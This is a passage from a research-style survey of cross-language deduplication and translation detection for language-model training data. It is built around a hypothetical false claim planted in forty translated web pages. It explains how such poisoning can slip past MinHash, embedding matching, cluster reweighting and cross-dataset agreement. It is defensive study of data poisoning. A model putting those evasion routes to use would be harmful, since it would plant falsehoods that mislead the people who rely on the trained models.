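The program groups matching documents into clusters and keeps one document from each.

Light editing lowers the similarity s quickly, since changing one word changes up to five sequences. Replacing one word in every twenty on a 500-word page lowers s to about 0.6. An English page and its Finnish translation share almost no five-word sequences, even if both use the name Cultramive. If s is 0.01, the chance of a match is about one in 700 trillion.

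Usually the software never compares pages in different languages. Penedo and colleagues ran MinHash separately for each language, and *CulturaX* (2023), a dataset in 167 languages, did the same. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) instead describes a single comparison of tens of billions of documents for a Chinese–English model. Even if MinHash compares pages across languages, it can't recognise translations.

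### Comparing meaning

Finding translations requires a measure of meaning. A multilingual embedding model supplies one by turning a sentence or document into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, as in the matching behind Thompson and colleagues' groups of translated web sentences. The standard comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated:

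cosine similarity = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

Researchers developed this kind of matching to collect examples for translation software. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) distinguishes two approaches. Global mining compares all the text in one language with all the text in another. Hierarchical mining first looks for likely pairs of documents, for example by their web addresses, and compares text only within those pairs. Hierarchical mining takes less computation and should work well when one publisher's translations have similar addresses, as with the Yiddish pages described earlier. But it would miss copies reposted on an unrelated site.

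In *Bailong*, Chen and Li (2024) used embeddings to remove duplicates from the training data for a model in Traditional Chinese and English. After running MinHash, they embedded the documents with a multilingual model, grouped them into clusters, and compared only documents in the same cluster. They then deleted one of any two documents with a cosine similarity above 0.9. The multilingual embeddings could have matched Chinese documents with English ones, but they processed each source of text separately, and the English text came from its own source, so no Chinese document was compared with an English one.

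Clustering can also separate translations before they are compared. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering beyond Language* that embeddings from Llama 2 7B, which had no special training for this task, grouped by language. In 36.2% of comparisons, a sentence was closer to an unrelated sentence in its own language than to its translation.

Lin and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining the model. They averaged the model's internal representations of each sentence across 15 languages, found the main directions in which languages differed from the average, and removed those directions. On a test of finding translations between English and a few widely used languages, the score rose from 44 to 97 out of 100 with one prompting method. On a test with about 200 languages, it rose only from 25 to 49. *Mobilizing the Archive* (2026) also warns that multilingual embeddings may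 work poorly in languages with very little text.

### Accuracy and cost

One alternative is to translate everything into English first. Pasch, Petridis and Cutura (2024) compared the two methods in *Multilingual De-Duplication Strategies*, using about 112,000 job advertisements in 24 languages. Cleaning the text and removing identical advertisements left 61,500, or 1.9 billion possible pairs. They used a search index to find each advertisement's 100 nearest neighbours, which reduced the number of comparisons to about 6 million.

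They scored the results with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged pairs that really are duplicates) and recall (the share of real duplicates that the method flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Method | F1 | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual embeddings | 60% | about 1 hour |
| Translation into English, then English embeddings | 82% | about 9 hours |
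| The same, with rules about company, location and language | 89% | not reported |

Pasch and colleagues did not report precision and recall separately. The scores also include advertisements reworded in the same language, so they don't separately measure how well either method finds translations. The multilingual model did poorly with less common languages. For example, it matched a Lithuanian advertisement for a shift manager with one for a quality controller. Both methods also ignored any text past a set length, and the English one truncated 43% of the advertisements.

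At the same speeds, a hundred machines would take about a month to process the 5 billion documents in FineWeb2 with multilingual embeddings, and about ten months with translation. These estimates are rough, because web pages are often longer than job advertisements but translation requests can run in parallel. Embedding a dataset of this size is expensive but possible.

False matches may be a bigger obstacle. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, used embeddings to find duplicates in English web text and had GPT-4o check a sample. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.99 or more, 37.5% of pairs were false matches. Specialised documents share so much terminology that different texts can look the same.

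A similarity threshold is harder to choose when the pages being compared are in different languages. *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each translation direction because typical similarity scores vary between language pairs. A single threshold for all forty languages could miss the Finnish copy and also delete unrelated Spanish pages.

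### When a translation acts as a repeat

Whether a translation acts as a duplicate in training may depend on how strong the model is. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, translated 1,000 English web texts into Chinese, French and German, then calculated how training on each version would change a model's weights. In stronger models, a text and its translation consistently produced more similar changes than two unrelated English texts did, but in weaker models they often did not.

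Kazdan and colleagues express this as the number of different texts that a set of copies is worth. For n versions of one text, their formula reduces to

effective number of texts = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

where ρ is the similarity of the weight changes, apart from what all documents have in common. If ρ is 0, forty versions are worth forty different texts. If ρ is 0.1, they are worth about eight, and if it is 1, they are worth one. For a developer, a high ρ means wasted training. For a planted claim, it means that the copies all change the weights in the same direction, much like repetition in one language.

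This suggests that removing translations could become more important as models improve, and that scores of 1% to 6% for a foreign exposure may be too low for the strongest models. But Kazdan and colleagues compared translations only with unrelated texts. A German article on the same subject that made a different claim might have changed the weights in a similar way. They also used exact copies to measure the harm from duplicates, because the models they could afford to train were too small to recognise translations.

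### The number of languages as a warning sign

Matching across languages would also show how many languages each text appears in. A high number is some evidence of poor quality, since Thompson and colleagues found worse translations among sentences that appeared in more languages. It is much weaker evidence that a text is false or part of a campaign.

A filter that removes text simply because it appears in many languages would remove the Bible. Penedo and colleagues found that in 70% of FineWeb2's combinations of language and script, more than half of the documents came from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, so the filter could delete most of the text in some of these languages. It would also flag ordinary businesses. *WebFAQ* (2025) collects questions and answers from websites that publish the same help pages in several languages, often as literal translations, so that all their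 customers get the same information.

The count would be more useful alongside the number of independent publishers. Forty pages about Cultramive from one publisher, with no mention of the company anywhere else, would deserve a closer look. But a real bicycle company that sells in forty countries could produce the same pattern, so a person or another program would still have to judge whether the publisher is trustworthy.

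The scoring Li and colleagues used for *CuraWeb* shows how such a warning could be gradual. A match with a similarity of at least 0.99 adds 8 points to a document's score, and a slightly weaker match adds 7. The program removes the document only if the total exceeds 10, so one very close match is not enough but two are. This scoring reduced false matches in the highest range from 37.5% to 28.03%. Similar scoring for translations could keep a page with one translation and catch a page with thirty-nine, though the points would need adjusting for each pair of languages.

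A high count would also miss some coordinated publishing, since many of the Pravda network's stories may appear in only a few languages.

### What current datasets do with duplicates

Recent datasets differ in where their builders looked for duplicates and whether they treated repetition as waste or a sign of quality. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) covers English, *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) covers European Portuguese, and *DunbaaBERT* (2026) describes an Urdu dataset.

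| Dataset | Where it looks for duplicates | What it does with them |
|---|---|---|
| *CulturaX* | Within each language that has over 100,000 documents | Keeps one |
| *The FineWeb Datasets* | Within each crawl | Keeps one per crawl |
| *FineWeb2* | Within each language, across all crawls | Keeps one and records the number of copies |
| *Fine PT-PT Web* | Within each collection | Keeps one, with more weight for larger clusters up to a limit |
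| *DunbaaBERT* | Across the whole Urdu dataset, identical lines only | Keeps one |

If Common Crawl collects an unchanged page in ten crawls, the English dataset can contain all ten copies. FineWeb2 keeps one copy and records how many there were. Developers can use that number to repeat the page during training, which Penedo and colleagues call "rehydration".

They based the number of repeats on quality. For each cluster size, they checked how many documents their quality filters removed. In most of the languages they examined, the filters removed more of the documents with either a single copy or the most copies than of those in between. They repeated documents from the best cluster size ten times, used those from sizes with below-average quality once, and gave the rest a number in between. Models trained on the reweighted text generally did better on tests of knowledge and language.

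Reweighting pages by cluster size could restore some of the repetition that deduplication removes. If ten French websites carried the same planted page, MinHash would keep one copy, and the reweighting might then repeat it up to ten times. Cluster size also includes repeated crawls of a single address, so a page can appear popular just because it stayed online.

Translations are neither removed as duplicates nor given extra repeats. If each version of the Cultramive page appeared once in its own language, all forty would look unique. In French, unique pages get no extra repeats.

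### Agreement between datasets

Deduplication can also show which documents several research groups chose to keep. In *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, Alrashed and Orabona (2025) treat this agreement as a sign of quality. They combined existing datasets in Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, ran MinHash within each language, and selected documents that appeared in at least two datasets. In Arabic, deduplication reduced 300.9 billion tokens to 177.8 billion, and selection left 54.1 billion.

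They then trained models with 1.46 billion weights on about 29 billion tokens from each version. The table gives average test scores, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Language | Best single dataset | All datasets without duplicates | Documents in at least two datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.154 | 0.153 | 0.161 |
| Hindi | 0.080 | 0.089 | 0.087 |
| Turkish | 0.194 | 0.203 | 0.204 |

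Agreement clearly helped only in Arabic. In the other two languages, simply combining the datasets worked about as well. The tests covered reading, reasoning and general knowledge, so they don't show whether agreement favours true statements over false ones.

The datasets are also less independent than the idea requires. Most of them are filtered versions of Common Crawl, and *CulturaX* was partly built from an earlier dataset, mC4. Two datasets can contain the same page because both started with it and neither filtered it out. Ordinary filters do little to single out planted text, so checking that a page appears in both datasets gives little protection against it.

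Alrashed and Orabona guard against one kind of false agreement by counting datasets rather than copies, so ten copies within one dataset count once. But copies on different websites give a text more chances to enter several datasets. Suppose each of five datasets has a 10% chance of keeping any given copy. With one copy, the chance that at least two datasets contain the text is 8%. With ten nearly identical copies, it is 95%. These figures assume that each dataset keeps or drops each copy independently. If the datasets' filters shared the same weaknesses, a single copy would be more likely to enter at least two datasets, and additional copies would add less.

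Translated copies don't currently gain this advantage, because the method can't match a Turkish page to an Arabic one. If developers extended it across languages without identifying publishers, one publisher's forty translations could look like agreement among many publishers.

### Deleting copies or reducing their weight

A developer who has found the forty Cultramive pages could delete all but one, or keep them all and train on each less often. The table shows how much of the claim's effect would remain under each option, measured in native exposures, assuming that every page reached the training data, that the effects of different languages add together, and that a foreign exposure has 0.9% or 5.9% of the effect of a native one.

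| Treatment | For a question in English | For a question in Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all forty pages | 1.35 to 3.30 | 1.35 to 3.30 |
| Keep only the English page | 1.00 | 0.009 to 0.059 |
| Give each page 1/40 of its normal weight | 0.03 to 0.08 | 0.03 to 0.08 |

Deleting the translations would have a limited effect on English answers, because those depend mostly on the English page. The main benefit would be in the other thirty-nine languages, where the model would no longer see the claim at all. The choice of which page to keep therefore matters a great deal. Alrashed and Orabona's software keeps whichever page it processes first, which is fine for near-identical pages but would be arbitrary for translations.

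Reducing each page's weight treats all forty languages equally, but it weakens a true article in forty languages as much as a false one. A milder rule could divide the weight by the square root of 40, leaving 0.21 to 0.52 native exposures in every language.

Parallel text helped facts cross between languages in Blum and colleagues' small models. Removing it from a real dataset might stop some planted claims from crossing, but true facts would cross less often too. Some developers add translated text on purpose, as the title of *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) indicates.

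*CulturaX* did not deduplicate languages with 100,000 documents or fewer, to avoid shrinking their data further. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) similarly skips deduplication of human-labelled examples in an embedding model's training data, for languages where the model is weak and data is scarce. These exceptions are sensible, but they leave repeated text in the languages where a few publishers can already supply a large share of the data.

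A third option is to keep every translation for training but count them as one source wherever the number of sources matters. The model would still learn Finnish from the Finnish page, but the page wouldn't count as further agreement. The model would be trained on the claim just as often, so this does not replace lower weights.

Counting a cluster once makes more sense in web search, where copies can look like independent confirmation. It also takes much less computation there, because ten search results form only 45 pairs. A search assistant could translate the results, compare every pair, and pass one page from each cluster to the model. This would probably work better than leaving the copies in with a warning, which had little effect on the two smallest models in Metales and colleagues' experiment.

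### The same claim in different documents

All of these methods compare documents, but one claim can appear in documents that are otherwise unrelated. A news story, a product review and a forum post could each contain the claim that Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles, but their embeddings would mainly reflect the rest of the text. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted escaped deduplication for the same reason.

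Software could instead extract individual claims and compare those. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a system that checks claims, used a similar comparison to remove duplicates from its training data. MinHash removed near-identical claims but missed paraphrases, so a second step removed any claim with a cosine similarity of 0.70 or more to an earlier one. Those claims were already separate sentences, whereas a program would first have to find the claims in the billions of pages used to train a language model.

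Software that matches documents by claim may group a false story with its corrections, because an article that debunks a claim usually repeats it. If the software keeps only one document from the group, it may delete the corrections. Reducing the weight of the whole group would weaken the influence of both and leave the model's preference between them largely unchanged.

*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) offers a partial test of how planted text survives deduplication, using markers that data owners plant to detect later whether a model was trained on their text. Exact deduplication left 96% of the markers in place, MinHash left 73%, and paraphrasing all the text left 31%. But the markers were neither translations of one another nor false claims.

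None of these studies tested whether deduplication across languages weakens a planted claim. Researchers could test this by adding translated articles about invented facts to ordinary web text. They could train one model on all the text, a second after deleting the translations that the software found, and a third after giving those translations less weight. Comparing how strongly each model prefers the invented claims in each language would show how much protection the methods give, and comparing scores on ordinary facts would show how much useful knowledge they remove.

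## Detecting translated text

A translation detector can work from a single page, whereas software that matches copies needs another version to compare. If a developer has collected only the Finnish page out of the forty about Cultramive, the detector may still identify it as a translation from its wording. It can't determine whether the claim is true or how many other versions exist.

### What a detector measures

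Translated text differs statistically from text that people write directly in the same language, even when the translation has no mistakes. Linguists call these differences translationese. Some are traces of the original language, such as its word order. Others come from translating itself, which tends to produce simpler and more explicit sentences.

A detector looking for these differences can be misled by a text's topic, so many detectors count function words, such as "the", "of" and "whereas", which appear in text on any subject. Valentini, Wright and colleagues trained a classifier on German speeches from the European Parliament (*An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, 2026). Frequent use of *auch* ("also") was the strongest single sign that a speech was not a translation, while *äußerst* ("extremely") suggested that it was.

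A program can measure word order by replacing each word with its part of speech, so that "the company sells bicycles" becomes article, noun, verb, noun, and then counting short sequences of these labels. Measures of sentence structure include the number of clauses and the distance between words that depend on each other. Predictability is the probability a language model assigns to the text. A model trained on translations should predict a new translation better than a model trained on original writing does.

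No single measure is decisive, and short texts give a weak signal. Kunilovskaya (2026), in *Translationese as a Rational Response to Translation Task Difficulty*, combined up to 37 structural features to distinguish original from translated speeches in English and German. The F1 score was 74% to 84% on whole speeches, but 56% to 61% on segments of about 20 to 28 words, where guessing would give about 50%.

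### Translated, machine-translated or machine-written

Researchers test detectors on three tasks that are easy to confuse. The table gives the right answers for four kinds of Finnish page.

| Page | Translated or original? | Human or machine translation? | Human-written or machine-generated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it in Finnish | Original | Neither | Human-written |
| A professional translated a person's English article | Translated | Human | Human-written |
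| Software translated a person's English article | Translated | Machine | Disputed |
| A chatbot wrote it directly in Finnish | Original | Neither | Machine-generated |

Software that looks for machine-generated text often misjudges human writing that has been machine-translated. *CEAID* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers machine-translated human-written texts from seven languages into English. Detectors wrongly flagged the translations more often than text people had written in English. *Real, Fake, or Manipulated?* (2025) therefore treats translation as a separate category, but reports that similar kinds of machine-influenced text were hard to tell apart when they came from unfamiliar models.

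*A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) also treats machine translation as a legitimate use, distinct from machine-generated misinformation. That distinction depends on the publisher's purpose, which the wording may not reveal.

These detectors can also fail on ordinary human writing. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites an audit in which freely available detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text as machine text.

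### Telling machine translation from human translation

Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) report the broadest recent test in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*. They fine-tuned two multilingual language models, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, to label a text as a human or machine translation without seeing the source text. For English and Spanish, they used 110,000 examples from EU legislation, about half translated by professional translators and half by four open translation systems. For Afrikaans and Swahili, they had only 3,000 examples per language, from the FLORES+ translation benchmark.

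The researchers then tested the detectors on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text, using single sentences or passages of up to 300 tokens. They measured balanced accuracy, because the tests contained far more machine translations than human ones:

balanced accuracy = (share of human translations labelled human + share of machine translations labelled machine) / 2

Guessing would score 50%.

| Language and kind of text | mDeBERTa, sentences | mDeBERTa, passages | XLM-R, sentences | XLM-R, passages |
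|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, legislation | 66% | 80% | 71% | 66% |
| English, medical | 52% | 74% | 51% | 86% |
| English, conversation | 58% | 76% | 54% | 80% |
| Spanish, legislation | 65% | 69% | 64% | 77% |
| Spanish, medical | 67% | 78% | 66% | 80% |
| Afrikaans, FLORES+ | 67% | 97% | 64% | 87% |
| Afrikaans, conversation | 67% | 94% | 75% | 80% |
| Swahili, FLORES+ | 66% | 73% | 64% | 75% |
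| Swahili, conversation | 59% | 62% | 55% | 84% |

Longer passages helped in every case but one. The exception is odd because XLM-R did worst in English on legislation, the kind of text it had trained on. Results vary too much between these two similar detectors to reliably predict how either would do on a new kind of web page.

The high scores for Afrikaans come from an easier test. All the Afrikaans and Swahili machine translations came from the four systems that had produced the training examples. In English and Spanish, the researchers also tested the detectors on translations by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had produced none of the training examples. On longer passages, the detection rate for these translations was 6 to 12 percentage points lower than for translations by the systems used in training.

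False alarms were common too. In the longer English passages, the detectors labelled 19% to 36% of human translations as machine translations.

Asking a chatbot worked much worse. When Yemanberhan and colleagues asked the same three commercial models to label English translations as human or machine, the models identified only 14% to 30% of the machine translations. Adding six labelled examples to the prompt did not reliably help. Newer models may do better. People also find the task hard. In *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation Personalization* (2025), two people labelled 100 English paragraphs from *Pinocchio* as human or machine translations and were right about 60% of the time.

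Yemanberhan and colleagues used only translated texts, so their results don't show how these detectors would perform on original pages. A developer would have to test that before using them to filter the web.

### Telling translations from originals

Researchers have for years separated translations from originals almost perfectly when all the text came from one source. Rabinovich and Wintner (2016), in *Unsupervised Identification of Translationese*, showed how misleading such results could be. They trained classifiers to distinguish English originals from French-to-English translations, using counts of function words in chunks of about 2,000 tokens. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy on each kind of text.

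| Training text | European Parliament | Canadian Parliament | Literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | 94.7% | 60.8% | 56.2% |
| Canadian Parliament | 59.7% | 98.1% | 58.7% |
| Literature | 64.3% | 61.5% | 97.3% |

A classifier that was nearly perfect on one parliament did little better than chance on the other. Training on two of the three sources and testing on the third gave only 60% to 64% accuracy. A program that grouped mixed chunks of text by similarity sorted them by source instead of separating translations from originals. Differences in genre and topic were larger than those caused by translation.

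Riley, Caswell and colleagues (2019), in *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*, tried to remove the influence of topic. They trained one classifier to separate original French news from English news machine-translated into French. It could use topic as a clue, since English and French newspapers cover different events. They trained another to separate French news from the same sentences machine-translated into English and back. On human translations, the first classifier had an F1 score of 0.81 and the round-trip classifier 0.68. In German, the scores were 0.85 and 0.65. Topic may explain much of the gap, although round-trip translation may also leave different traces from those of a human translator.

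Neural classifiers score higher than feature-based ones, but may be more likely to rely on signals unrelated to translation. Kunilovskaya preferred the weaker structural features for this reason, even though the neural classifiers she tested were over 96% accurate on whole speeches.

Unreliable labels can also inflate accuracy. Valentini and colleagues' classifiers reached 99.4% in English and 99.8% in German and Spanish on 2,000-token chunks. On a cleaner dataset with only confirmed native speakers, accuracy fell to 94.2% in English, 96.7% in German and 88.5% in Spanish. The German and Spanish classifiers had less training text in the second test, but the English one had the same amount.

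Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, found lower accuracy. They trained a classifier on sequences of parts of speech in novels, and it correctly classified 76% of paragraphs from novels it had not seen.

Newer detectors therefore do better on unfamiliar kinds of English text, but they have not solved the problem. Their passage-level scores are 74% to 86%, compared with 56% to 64% in 2016. However, the newer scores come from distinguishing human and machine translations of the same sentences, so differences in topic could not affect the results.

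### The likelihood-ratio index

A design from 2025 deals with genre and topic by cancelling them out. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Translationese-index*, had a large model translate English passages into Chinese twice, once very literally and once idiomatically. They fine-tuned one copy of a small language model on the literal translations and another copy on the idiomatic ones. The index compares the probabilities that the two copies give to a new translation:

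index = log P(translation | source, literal model) − log P(translation | source, idiomatic model)

If the log probability is −60 under the literal model and −63 under the idiomatic one, the index is 3, and the translation is about 20 times as likely under the literal model. An unusual topic should lower both log probabilities by a similar amount, so the index should change little.

The researchers trained the two models on passages from *Oliver Twist* and tested whether the index could separate literal from idiomatic translations of other texts. The table compares the index with a fine-tuned XLM-R classifier.

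| Test text | Index | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| *Oliver Twist*, same translating model | 95.8% | 95.0% |
| Other texts, another translating model, or both | 90.5–95.2% | 68.9–87.9% |
| Translations into German | 79.0% | 56.8% |
| Translations into French | 82.3% | 60.7% |

The index clearly held up better than XLM-R on unfamiliar text, though the comparison favours it somewhat. The researchers chose the cutoff that gave the index its best accuracy on each test, but made no such adjustment for XLM-R. They had also asked for extreme translations. On 150 ordinary machine translations, the index's correlation with human ratings of translationese was at most 0.42.

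The index measures how literal a translation is, not whether a text is a translation. It also requires the source text, which a developer looking at one Finnish page would not have. It may be more useful after matching software has found a likely original.

### Text that models write directly

Text that looks translated but isn't is a growing problem for detectors. Valentini and colleagues asked Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B to write parliamentary speeches directly in several languages. Their classifier, trained only on human originals and human translations, labelled 60.2% of Gemini's German speeches and 37.6% of Llama's as translations. In Spanish, the figures were 56.6% and 34.7%. They were lower in Greek and Pashto, even though models have much less training text in those languages.

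On the cleaner dataset, the classifier found little or no translationese in the models' English, but it flagged their German 18 to 26 percentage points more often. So a general chatbot style does not seem to explain the whole effect. The models may work partly through English internally, or they may imitate translated text in their training data. The prompts may also have contributed, because the models had to continue opening sentences that seem to have been translated from English.

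*SEACrowd* (Lovenia, Mahendra and colleagues, 2024) found even higher rates in Southeast Asia. Its classifier, which was 79% accurate across nine languages, classified 83% of GPT-4's answers as closer to translations than to natural text. But it also classified 91% of all the models' English answers that way. Since English dominates most models' training data, the classifier was probably responding partly to chatbots' writing style.

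A developer's translation filter could remove a product page that a chatbot wrote in Finnish for a Finnish shop owner, although the page has no original in another language. For the developer, this is a false alarm. The false-alarm rates that researchers measure on human writing will therefore be too low for a web with a lot of model-written text.

### Why better translation weakens the signal

Better translation software leaves fewer obvious mistakes. Yemanberhan and colleagues sorted machine translations into three levels of quality. With longer passages, mDeBERTa caught 88% of the worst translations and 55% of the best, while the prompted chatbots caught about 46% and 16%. XLM-R caught about 82% of both, so some detectors must rely on traces that have little to do with quality.

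GPT-4's translations still show those traces. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) found substantial translationese in over 40% of them. For example, GPT-4 translated "suffer" in "suffer night blindness" into a literal Chinese equivalent that Chinese speakers would not normally use for a disease.

Professional translations can also be recognised as translations. In the experiment on novels, 27.5% of human translations looked more like originals than translations, compared with 21.4% of those by Google Translate and 15.3% of those by TranslateGemma, a newer language model. The age of the novels may explain part of the difference, because the English originals dated from 1800 to 1930 and the software writes modern English. Still, the result suggests that better software could produce translations that are hard to tell from human ones but still recognisable as translations. As software improves, the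 quality gap that Thompson and colleagues used to infer machine translation on the web should also shrink.

### What a flag means

Even an accurate detector of translated text would be a poor way to find a campaign, because most translations are legitimate. Suppose that 2% of the documents in a dataset are campaign translations, 40% are legitimate translations and 58% are originals. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of translations and wrongly flags 10% of originals, which is better than most of the results above.

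| Kind of document | Share of all documents | Flagged, as a share of all documents | Share of flagged documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign translations | 2% | 1.8% | 4% |
| Legitimate translations | 40% | 36.0% | 83% |
| Originals | 58% | 5.8% | 13% |
| Total | 100% | 43.6% | 100% |

The detector flags 43.6% of the documents, and only about 4% of those belong to the campaign. Even a perfect detector would flag 42% of the documents, and only 4.8% of those would belong to the campaign. If models had written half of the originals and the detector flagged 60% of those model-written originals, it would flag about 58% of all documents, and the campaign's share of flagged documents would fall to about 3%.

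A flag is more useful when combined with other evidence. In this example, campaign pages are about 2.1 times as likely to be flagged as other pages, so a flag multiplies the odds that a page belongs to the campaign by 2.1. Evidence about source and timing could be far stronger. Suppose campaign pages are 100 times as likely as other pages to sit on a network of sites that share servers and publish the same stories in dozens of languages within minutes. Finding a page on such a network would raise the probability that it belongs to the campaign from 2% to 67% without any detector, and a flag would then raise it to 81%.

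That last step assumes that the two kinds of evidence are independent, but often they are not. Nearly every page on a multilingual network is a translation, whether the publisher is a propaganda outlet or a hotel chain, so a flag there adds almost no information. A flag is more informative when it contradicts the site's description of itself. A site that presents itself as a local Finnish newsroom deserves a closer look if most of its articles look like translations.

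Checking many pages from the same site also makes the detector more reliable. If its errors were independent, a detector with the error rates above would flag more than half of 20 original pages as translated less than once in a million times. But pages on one site share a style and a subject, so a detector that is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about many.

After matching software has found a group of copies, a detector could also help identify which page is the original. A developer who keeps only one version could then choose it less arbitrarily.

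### The cost to small languages

Removing every flagged page would cut the campaign's share of the remaining documents from 2% to about 0.4%. It would also remove 90% of the legitimate translations and 10% of the originals. A developer might accept that loss in English, but smaller languages have much less text. At the rates in the example, a filter would delete around 545 million of the roughly 1.25 billion words in *PashtoCorp* (2026). That is about ten times as much text as the entire Pashto part of CC-100, an earlier dataset, which has about 54 million words.

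The real loss could be larger, because translations, including those of the Bible, are more common in languages with less data. The filter would also discard translations that some developers make on purpose, such as the ten-language training dataset in *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*.

Detectors also tend to be less reliable in these languages. In the main tests by Valentini and colleagues, accuracy was over 99% in the four European languages and 87.5% in Pashto. They suspect that some of their "original" Pashto articles, which came from Wikipedia, were translations. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) had a similar problem when testing detectors of AI text in Kazakh, because some of the supposedly human passages read like machine translation. Without text known to be original, developers can't measure how often a detector wrongly flags original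 text.

A filter for translated text might not weaken a planted claim relative to the truth, because in a small language many of the pages that contradict the claim, such as international news reports and encyclopedia articles, may also be translations.
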